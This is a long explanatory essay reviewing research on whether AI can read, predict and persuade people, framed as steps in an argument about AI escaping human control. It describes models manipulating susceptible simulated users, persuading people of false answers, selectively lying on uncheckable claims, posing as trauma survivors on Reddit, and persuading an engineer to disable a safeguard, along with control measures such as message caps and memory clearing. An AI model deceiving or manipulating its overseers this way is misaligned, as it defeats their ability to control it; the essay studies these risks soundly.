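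The best-known evidence that machines can judge personality better than people do is a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. Their program predicted how Facebook users would describe their own personality in a questionnaire, using only the pages the users had "liked". Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the users' answers, against 0.49 for ratings by a Facebook friend. The program did better than a colleague with about 10 Likes, but needed about 300 to match a spouse.

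If scores follow a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of 0.49 will correctly say whether someone is above or below average on a trait about 66% of the time, and a judge with a correlation of 0.56 about 69% of the time. The friends had also filled in only a short questionnaire, while the program had learned from thousands of users which Likes go with which answers. In 2018, Danny Azucar and colleagues combined studies of many kinds of online data and found lower correlations, from 0.29 to 0.40 depending on the trait.

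Language models need no such training but are less accurate. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook posts and found an average correlation of 0.29, equivalent to being right about 59% of the time on the same assumption. In a later experiment, Peters and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot. The correlation was about 0.22 when the chatbot made ordinary conversation, but 0.44, well above the figure for Facebook posts, when it was instructed to draw out the person's personality.

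### Predicting what someone will do

A trait is a poor guide to what someone will do on a given day. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to predict something more specific, people's answers to a long social survey. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, told it to answer the survey as that person, and compared its answers with the person's own.

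The model gave the same answer as the person 69% of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their own answers 81% of the time, so the model did about 85% as well as they did. A version given only details such as age, sex and political views scored 71% on this relative measure, so much of the model's success came from that basic information and the rest came from the interview. The study includes no comparison with a friend who had heard the same interview.

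Such imitations do worse on new questions. In 2025 Tianyi Peng and colleagues built "digital twins" of survey participants from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the twins and the people. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2. The detailed data helped somewhat to tell people apart, but hardly helped to predict a person's exact answer.

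Language models are better at predicting choices in simple experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' models did in almost every case. But Centaur was given each participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, and participants had far fewer options than people have in everyday life.

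Real lives have been much harder to predict. In a 2020 competition run by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 160 teams used thousands of facts about children and their families to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple formula with four variables. The competition took place before today's language models existed, but more computing power would not help much if the errors came from events nobody had recorded, such as a new teacher or a lost job.

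The phone shop may do better, because it needs to predict only one decision a few days ahead and can check its predictions against thousands of results. Predicting whether a particular engineer will disable a safeguard is more like predicting the outcomes in Salganik's competition. Such an act is rare and has many causes, and there are few earlier cases to learn from.

### Decoding brain recordings

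Brain recordings might reveal thoughts that someone has not put into words or acted on. The most accurate systems need electrodes inside the skull. Nicholas Card and colleagues implanted them in a man who could barely speak because of a nerve disease, and a computer turned his attempts to speak into text. Erin Kunz and colleagues used implants to decode sentences people only imagined saying. Without surgery, Jerry Tang and colleagues used a brain scanner to reconstruct stories people heard, and Jarod Lévy and colleagues used magnetic sensors to work out what volunteers were typing.

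| Study | Equipment | What people did to train the system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues (2024) | 256 electrodes in the brain | Tried to speak, for about two hours in all before using a large vocabulary | Up to 97.5% of words right over the following months |
| Kunz and colleagues (2025) | Electrodes in the brain | Attempted or imagined speech | Up to 74% of words right |
| Tang and colleagues (2023) | Hospital-type scanner | Listened to stories for 16 hours | The gist of many passages, usually in different words |
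| Lévy and colleagues (2025) | Magnetic sensors in a shielded room | Typed sentences | 68% of letters right on average, 81% for the best volunteer |

Nobody could use this equipment on someone without her noticing, and she could resist it. When Tang's volunteers counted or silently named animals while a story played, the system could no longer reconstruct the story. A system trained on one person's brain also worked poorly on another's. Tang and Alexander Huth later used data from other people to cut the training for a new person to about an hour, but that person still had to lie in the scanner and pay attention.

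Kunz and colleagues found that an implant designed for attempted speech could pick up some inner speech that the person had not meant to share. They suggested keeping the system locked until the user imagines an unlikely phrase, which it recognised more than 98% of the time in their tests. People with implants may soon depend on such safeguards for their privacy.

### Whether machines are much better than people

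Machines clearly read people faster and more cheaply than people do. Their largest lead in accuracy is against computer opponents. When reading living people, they have been somewhat better than friends at judging personality from Likes and better than untrained people at spotting one kind of written lie. These results don't show that machines read people in general much better than people do. The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so today's may be better, but the studies don't measure by how much.

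High scores on stories are a poor reason to expect equally high scores with living people. A story's author has picked out the few facts that matter and knows what the characters think. A customer in the phone shop leaves out important facts, says things she does not mean, and may not know yet whether she will leave. Skill does not even carry over reliably from one kind of story to another, as GPT-5.1's uneven scores show.

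The tests therefore support the reading step mainly as a forecast. Models have improved quickly. In 2023 they failed when a label was changed, and three years later they handled most such changes. People also scored low in Ickes's experiments, which leaves room for a machine to overtake them. The prediction step has weaker support, because even after a two-hour interview with someone, a model could only roughly predict their survey answers.

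## Experiments that pit AI against human persuaders

The third step of the argument is that machines could influence people. Researchers can test this by having a machine and a person each try to persuade similar listeners, then comparing how much the listeners change their minds.

In early experiments, AI and human persuaders were usually about equally persuasive. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg and Ibrahim tested written messages about divisive American issues on 4,955 people and found that GPT-4's were about as persuasive as those of professional persuaders. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters, won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026) describes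 a 2025 analysis that pooled seven studies and also found rough parity. Results varied widely between studies, depending on the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Newer models in live conversation have done better.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose the most favorable analysis afterwards.

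In the first three experiments, paid online volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Software randomly paired each volunteer with a person arguing for the proposal, an AI arguing for it, or an AI chatting about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told the volunteers whether their partner was a person or an AI. The software also blocked copying and pasting to keep the human persuaders from using text from a chatbot.

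The unrelated chat served as the control. Someone's second rating may differ from her first because she was unsure to begin with, or because she thinks the researchers want her to change her mind. People in the control group might change their ratings for the same reasons, so the researchers could subtract the change in that group from the change in the others.

AI shifted ratings by an average of 13.9 points more than the control chat did. These are points on the agreement scale, though researchers call them percentage points. A shift that size would move someone from 40 to about 54. It does not mean that 14% of listeners changed sides. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on which group the persuader came from.

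The human persuaders competed for cash bonuses of up to £1,000, and the experts could prepare in advance. AI beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None in particular | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Had competed at world championships and practised for about 1.5 hours | 4.6 |
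| Professional canvassers | Had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 |

The canvassers did no better than amateurs who had won an online contest, perhaps because canvassers normally work face to face and had to type.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual who was more persuasive than AI. They estimated that persuasiveness within a group had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, which would put AI more than six standard deviations above the average debater. But each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure anyone's skill precisely, and the researchers may have missed a few exceptional people.

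In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and people who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more. AI's lead over the canvassers was therefore 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). Jack Clark gives the lead as 10.8 pence in his newsletter, *Import AI 462*, using the figure from the first version of the paper.

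The control group addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that people often give a bonus to charity unprompted. Their objection that the stakes are too low still applies, because giving away 21 pence that one has just received is a very small sacrifice.

### Volume or insight

AI may have won because it understood its listeners better or because it gave them more to think about. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the second explanation by changing the human persuaders first and then the AI.

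The researchers invited 43 of the debaters back and gave them a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters improved, but AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The researchers then held the AI to the length and speed of a human debater. The difference was large to begin with:

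| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying |
|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 second |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 seconds |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds |

With these limits, the AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and people.

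The AI only tied with the human persuaders when it had to be brief, which is the best evidence that its lead did not come from reading people better. Choosing the right argument for a listener matters most when there is time for only a few, so better insight should have preserved some of that lead. The human persuaders' accounts also suggest that insight mattered little. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts.

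The experiments don't rule out a role for insight. The researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information, so they didn't test how well it could persuade by drawing someone out and playing on what she revealed. The tie shows only that the AI chose its arguments no better than coached champions did, and the champions may be good at reading people. The limits also changed length, speed and the number of claims at once. When the AI was slower and briefer, listeners' ratings of how understood they felt fell by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points.

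Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or listeners might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Or a longer list might work because it is more likely to include the claim that a particular listener cares about. In that case, making many claims would be a substitute for reading people. Suppose only one of 20 arguments for a proposal would move a particular listener. A person with time for four random arguments has a 20% chance of including it, while a machine that makes 12 random arguments has a 60% chance. To do as well, the person would have to know the listener well enough to include the right argument among her four 60% of the time.

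So machines may influence people through volume without the first two steps of the argument, as they can by trial and error. But volume is easier to restrict than insight. A company could cap the length and speed of the messages an AI sends to the staff who oversee it, and check that the cap was working. Under the cap, the AI would still be about as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

### Persuading people of false answers

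To escape human control, a machine would probably have to convince people of false things. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues tested whether AI can do this better than people. They paid participants to answer ten two-choice quiz questions. Some participants worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the software secretly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The human persuaders earned money when the participant chose the answer they had argued for.

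| Who the participant talked to | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the truth | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| A person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's false arguments led participants to get wrong about one in five of the questions they would otherwise have got right, compared with about one in nine for false arguments made by people. The participants had money at stake and knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. But the questions covered topics such as trivia and visual illusions, on which few people have firm views.

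The result held up only partly with another model, DeepSeek v3, which was better than people at arguing for false answers but not significantly better at arguing for true ones. This comparison is weaker because Liu and colleagues reused the human persuaders' results from the first experiment instead of recruiting new people.

Participants became warier of the AI as the quiz went on. At the start, the share of participants who followed Claude's advice was about 13 points higher than the share who followed a human persuader's, and this lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When participants stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice less often (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). When they resisted a human persuader's arguments for a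 wrong answer, they followed that person's later advice almost as often as before.

Sperber and colleagues describe this kind of vigilance, and it seems to work against machines. It may have worked here because Claude had to argue for falsehoods at random, on easy questions as well as hard ones, and people could catch it on the easy ones. A machine that chose when to lie could keep its good record by making false claims only on questions nobody could check.

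People were much worse at noticing false claims in the policy conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners felt they had learned as much from either. In a quiz, people can sometimes check a claim against what they already know, but few can do that with a statistic about British policy.

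Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude won partly by sounding certain. It used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and persuaders who used more of them were more successful. This explanation has not held up well, because AI used fewer such words than people did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments and still won.

### What remained after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their listeners to rate the same policies again, after about ten months for most of them and five for some. In the conversations they could follow up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance.

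They also gave the people from the charity experiment another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations. Neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much people donated this time.

Persuasive effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which shares some authors with the ten-month study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. At that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but 14% remained in the ten-month study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

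The fading of persuasive effects matters a great deal for anyone who wants to change a country's politics, but much less for human control of the machine. A single conversation in January would do little to change a vote in November. Many conversations might do more, but nobody has yet tested whether their effects add up. An engineer persuaded to disable a safeguard, however, needs to stay persuaded only until it is disabled.

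### Getting people to listen

Critics of these experiments mostly accept that AI won them but doubt that the results carry over to elections, where nobody pays voters to read what a chatbot writes. Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI would cost a campaign between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful saving but not a revolutionary one.

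American campaigns tried AI text messages in the 2026 midterm elections. According to Tadepalli, one campaign found that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a partner at a firm that sells such texting said that 5% to 10% reply, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages. Even if AI moved everyone who replied by 13.9 points, the average shift among all the voters texted would be about a quarter of a point at a 1.7% reply rate and 1.4 points at a 10% rate. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) likewise predicts that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

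Tadepalli goes further and concludes that AI persuasion does not work outside the laboratory. He points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence about conversation, because an advertisement is not a conversation and many things can move an election by a few points. The low reply rates are a better argument, because a machine that wins almost every contest in the laboratory might still have little effect on a country if few people reply to it.

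Companies that run popular chatbots already have the attention that campaigns lack. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the models. A company might also tilt a debate without deciding to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with an AI about feminism, and their views became more favourable even when the researchers had not told the AI to take a side.

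The attention problem also does little to protect the people who control a machine. An engineer who works with an AI assistant reads its messages as part of her job, so she is more like the paid volunteers than like a voter who deletes a text.

### From policy opinions to the off switch

The engineer differs from the volunteers in other respects. They had chosen to talk with strangers, and people who would refuse to may be harder to persuade. The human persuaders were also strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI might not beat a persuader whom the listener already knows and trusts. If a machine asked the engineer for more access and a colleague of ten years told her to refuse, she might well side with the colleague.

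All these contests between AI and people also took place in writing, where a machine's speed gives it the greatest advantage. A person can say far more in 14 minutes than she can type, and a machine can't speak 300 words in under a second. Frantzi and colleagues' experiment found that AI can persuade aloud, and *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also found an effect in spoken conversations with 24 people, who could read a transcript as well. But neither experiment included human persuaders, so they don't show whether AI would keep its lead in speech.

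The most important difference is what the listener has to do. Moving a slider from 40 to 54 carries no penalty, breaks no rule, and never has to be explained. An engineer who disables a safeguard may lose her job, and her employer has probably told her in advance never to do it. A closer test would pay people to guard something, tell them that the AI is trying to get it released, let them consult one another, and take away a month's pay if they gave in.

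## Experiments on whether knowing the person makes AI more persuasive

In the 2026 contests, AI beat debaters and canvassers largely by making more claims, which requires no knowledge of the listener. The argument for loss of control depends on a machine becoming more influential as it reads people better. Researchers can test whether this happens by changing only what the persuader knows about the person.

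In 2017, before language models could write the messages, Sandra Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues ran one of the best-known early tests. They advertised a beauty retailer to women on Facebook whose Likes suggested that they were extraverted or introverted. Advertisements that matched a woman's personality led to up to 50% more purchases than those that did not. But the campaign reached about three million people and led to only 390 purchases, so matching added fewer than 100 sales. Critics pointed out that Facebook's software decided which members of each group saw each advertisement, so the women who saw matching advertisements may have differed in other ways from those who saw mismatched ones.

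### A profile worth less than half a point

In the largest test with language models, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, *Science*, December 2025). British adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100, explained their rating in writing, spent about nine minutes discussing the issue with an AI that was trying to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The researchers randomly chose whether to give the AI information about each participant.

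The researchers personalised the AI in three ways. In the simplest, they added the participant's rating and written explanation to the AI's instructions. They also trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with a fuller profile, including age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

The most elaborate method used a separate scoring model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a listener's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuader drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one with the highest score. In half the conversations, the scoring model also received the listener's profile.

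According to the preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). None of the three methods added more than one point in any experiment. The published abstract likewise ranks personalisation below training and instructions. Other changes to the AI made much more difference:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
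|---|---|
| Giving the AI information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Letting GPT-4.5 hold a conversation instead of writing one 200-word message | 3.60 |

The scoring model comes closest to the second step of the argument, because it predicts how a listener will respond to each thing the AI might say. Using it made open models about 2.3 points more persuasive, but adding information about the listener helped very little. The drafts may have been too similar for that information to matter, since they all came from the same model following the same strategy. The researchers expect that a scoring model free to choose between strategies would do better.

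Strategies that focus on the listener's mind also did poorly. The researchers told some AIs to fit their arguments to the listener's moral values, and others to draw out the listener's views at length before arguing. Both groups were less persuasive than AIs told only to be as persuasive as possible.

But an AI without a profile still learned something about the listener from what she said. Someone who says she is worried about her local hospital has revealed more about what might persuade her than her age and party would. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what a profile adds to a conversation, which may be much less than the full value of reading someone. The 3.6 points that GPT-4.5 gained from conversation may have come partly from responding to what listeners said and partly from having time to make more claims, two effects which the experiment does not separate.

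### Debates in which personal data seemed to help

A smaller experiment became the standard evidence that personal data make AI more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes against a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

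The table shows how the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent compare with the odds in debates against a person who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

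An 81.2% increase in the odds means that, when the two opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time. But this compares a machine that had the data with a person who did not, so measuring the data's contribution requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. Access to personal data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The researchers now advise caution about crediting personalisation. The earlier interpretation still appears in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive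 and cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

Despite the corrected result, the personal data may still have made GPT-4 more persuasive. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, too few to measure a moderate effect precisely. Salvi and colleagues estimated that the 81.2% corresponds to 0.36 of a point on their five-point scale, or about 9 points out of 100. On that rough conversion, the corrected interval runs from slightly below zero to about 12 points. The *Science* study's 0.43 points falls within that interval, so the two results may be consistent.

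If personal data did help more in the debates, the design could explain why. Participants argued a side they had not chosen, so their messages revealed little about what they thought, and GPT-4 could learn something from a profile that it could not learn from the debate. In the *Science* study, participants explained their own views.

GPT-4 could also write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages, so its choice of argument mattered more. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used the personal data to choose which issues to raise, since its style hardly changed. If so, a company that capped the length of an AI's messages to stop it from persuading people by writing more could make the AI's knowledge of the reader more valuable.

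Other experiments mostly suggest that personalisation adds little. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues found that choosing a political message by one characteristic of the reader could help, but using more characteristics did not detectably help further. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which customised messages did no better than a single basic argument. That experiment may have missed modest effects, because it also found no benefit from conversation, which clearly helped in the *Science* study.

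*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations to real charities. Some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were tailored to a different kind of person. AI's appeals outperformed people's across these three types, so AI's lead did not depend on tailoring the message to the reader.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

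The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part in research, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView who did not know they were in an experiment. Members of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and earned 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

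In one version of the experiment, a language model guessed each poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and the AI tailored its comment to these guesses. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short draft describing the experiment, reported that personalised comments did almost exactly as well as generic ones. As in the *Science* study, the generic AI could still respond to each person's views, because people on this forum explain their opinion and their reasons when they post.

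The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. It had broken their rule against undisclosed AI, and some of the accounts had posed as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, among others. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that an ethics committee had reviewed the project and that it was studying whether AI could reduce political polarisation. Reddit wanted the researchers "held accountable for their misdeeds", and the researchers dropped their plans to publish.

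The results therefore never went through peer review, and they deserve little weight. The invented life stories also make them hard to interpret. A poster may have changed her mind out of sympathy for a supposed survivor, whether or not the AI had guessed anything about the poster.

### When the persuader can see what the target knows and wants

Knowing someone's age and politics tells you little about what they are thinking. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared persuaders who were shown what their target knew and wanted with persuaders who had to find out.

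In the game, the persuader tries to get the target to choose a particular one of three proposals. In one scenario, each proposal could raise or lower the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. Suppose the target wants all three outcomes to rise but knows only some of the facts, and at first prefers proposal C. The persuader knows all the facts and wants the target to choose A. If the target learns that A would speed up development and that C would reduce safety, it switches to A. But if it also learns that B would increase both speed and trust, it chooses B.

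The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and keep quiet about others. There are nine facts in each game, and the target lacks four. Two of those four would win it over, while the other two would send it to the third proposal. If a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of success is:

chance of success = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

(7/9)ⁿ is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in square brackets is the chance of including both helpful ones, given that the harmful ones are avoided. The result peaks at 7.5% with six facts and falls to about 3% with 12. Saying more helped AI in the policy conversations, but in this game it makes failure more likely beyond six facts.

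The persuader was either a person or o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that always chose the best proposal for its assigned wishes, given the information it had. It answered truthfully when the persuader asked about that information or those wishes, but it volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. In the second, the targets were people playing a role with assigned wishes, and they earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best served those wishes. In the third, people chose according to their own wishes, which the researchers had estimated with a survey.

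| Target | Person persuading, mind hidden | o3 persuading, mind hidden | Person persuading, mind shown | o3 persuading, mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned wishes | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own wishes | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

When the program's knowledge and wishes were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It asked an average of 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, which reports an earlier version of the experiment, found the same weakness in an older model, o1-preview. That model succeeded 78% of the time when it could see what the target knew and wanted, but was not reliably better than chance when it could not. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about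 40% of games, and none of the models did so in more than 23%.

Against human targets, o3 no longer lost to human persuaders. It led whether the target's mind was shown or hidden, but its leads were statistically significant only when the mind was shown. Yet o3 hardly tried to learn about targets whose minds were hidden, asking only 0.4 questions per game when they had assigned wishes and 0.6 when they had their own.

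Moore and colleagues checked how the program would have responded to the same conversations. Of o3's games against people with assigned wishes and hidden minds, 51% persuaded the person, but only 2% would have persuaded the program. People may have been easier to persuade because they volunteered what they wanted, or because they went along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose by it. When people had their own wishes, o3 could also try to change those wishes. In one conversation, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

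Moore and colleagues conclude that models can persuade people without planning around what those people know and want, and that success at persuasion is therefore poor evidence of theory of mind. They acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the program for other reasons, such as trouble planning several steps ahead or adapting to a partner that volunteers no information.

Persuasion in the role-playing games was not usually exploitative, and some proposals suited both sides. The human targets almost never made a choice that was worse for them than the program's choice would have been, and in 19% of games they made a better one.

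The games in which o3 could see the target's mind support the argument for loss of control more than the paper's conclusion suggests. When the target was a program, seeing what the program knew and wanted raised o3's success rate from 6% to 65%. o3 could already use this information very well and mainly lacked the ability to obtain it. A future model might only need to ask more questions. People gained nothing from the same information, perhaps because they found it hard to work out which facts to reveal.

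The researchers designed the game so that no single message would work on every target, which makes reading the target as valuable as it can be. The gain was less certain with people. When people were assigned wishes, o3's rise from 51% to 66% was not significant. When they used their own, the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the rise from 43% is no longer significant if the analysis includes games the researchers excluded because the target's initial choice did not fit the survey.

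An engineer who oversees a misaligned machine is more like the target in this game than like someone discussing policy. The full truth would lead her to restrict the machine, so it has to choose which facts to tell her. But unlike the target in the game, she can look for the missing facts elsewhere, by reading the machine's logs or asking a colleague.

### Finding the few who are susceptible

A machine can also use information about people to choose whom to manipulate. In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy and booking travel. The models learned to deceive and manipulate users when this earned approval. One encouraged a simulated user recovering from addiction to take methamphetamine.

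When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly. Additional safety training and filtering the training data with a second model sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

An average approval rate can easily hide the manipulation of a few users. Suppose an honest reply wins approval from 60% of users, and a manipulative one wins approval from 90% of the susceptible 2% but only 10% of the rest. A model that cannot identify the susceptible users wins the most approval by being honest with everyone. If it can identify them, manipulating only that 2% raises its overall approval from 60% to just 60.6%, but training still rewards the gain.

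Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate users, and these may have been easier to please with bad advice than people are. The *Science* study has since shown that training on real people's reactions can make a model more persuasive, but not whether the small gain from personalisation was spread evenly across listeners. If a profile made the AI 20 points more persuasive with 2% of listeners and no more persuasive with the rest, the average gain would be 0.4 points, about what the researchers found. Although a gain of 0.4 points with every listener would hardly matter, a large gain with a few could help a machine that needs only one accomplice.

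### Better readers and longer relationships

These experiments are good evidence that giving today's models a short profile of a person makes them only slightly better at changing the average person's political opinions. They are weaker evidence about machines that read people far better, because the small gain has two possible explanations.

In the phone shop example, if customers differ a lot in what persuades them, raising the machine's accuracy at identifying their type from 70% to 72% adds 0.6 points to its success rate. If they differ little, the same gain requires raising accuracy from 50% to 70%. Perfect accuracy would add another 8.4 points in the first case but only 0.9 in the second. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure both the gain from a profile and how much the profile improved the AI's understanding of each person.

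Strategies that focused on the listener did poorly, and Tappin found that extra characteristics added nothing, which suggests that people differ little in what changes their political views. Moore and colleagues' game shows that knowing the person can help a lot when the right message for one person is wrong for another. This may often be true of decisions at work. An engineer who worries about missing a deadline and one who worries about being blamed for a failure may need opposite reasons to approve the same request.

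Companies may also soon have more revealing information than profile details such as age and party. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studies AI that adapts its persuasion to people's bodily signals without telling them. Such signals could show how someone reacts to an argument as she reads it.

Over a long relationship, a machine would collect thousands of a person's messages and a record of which of its suggestions she had accepted. It could then learn by trial and error what persuades her in particular. The short conversations in the *Science* study and in Salvi's debates gave the AI far less to learn from.

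*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) studied 38 American college students who each used a chatbot for about four hours. It found that models often became more sycophantic when given context from earlier interactions. Flattery might make people trust a machine more, but trust does not always change what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments on charitable giving in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language or personality altered people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

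A company can prevent some of this learning by regularly clearing its AI systems' memory of the staff who oversee them. The engineers would have to explain their work again after each clearing, and those under pressure would be tempted to turn the memory back on.

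## Chatbots and agents observed in use

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose the topic and told the AI to change people's minds. People who use a chatbot at home bring their own problems, and usually nobody has told it to persuade them of anything. Records of these conversations show how far people let a chatbot decide for them when they are free to ignore it, but the records include no control group. In a few well-documented episodes, a model's behaviour affected the company that made it, or an agent put pressure on someone who stood in its way.

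### Handing over judgement

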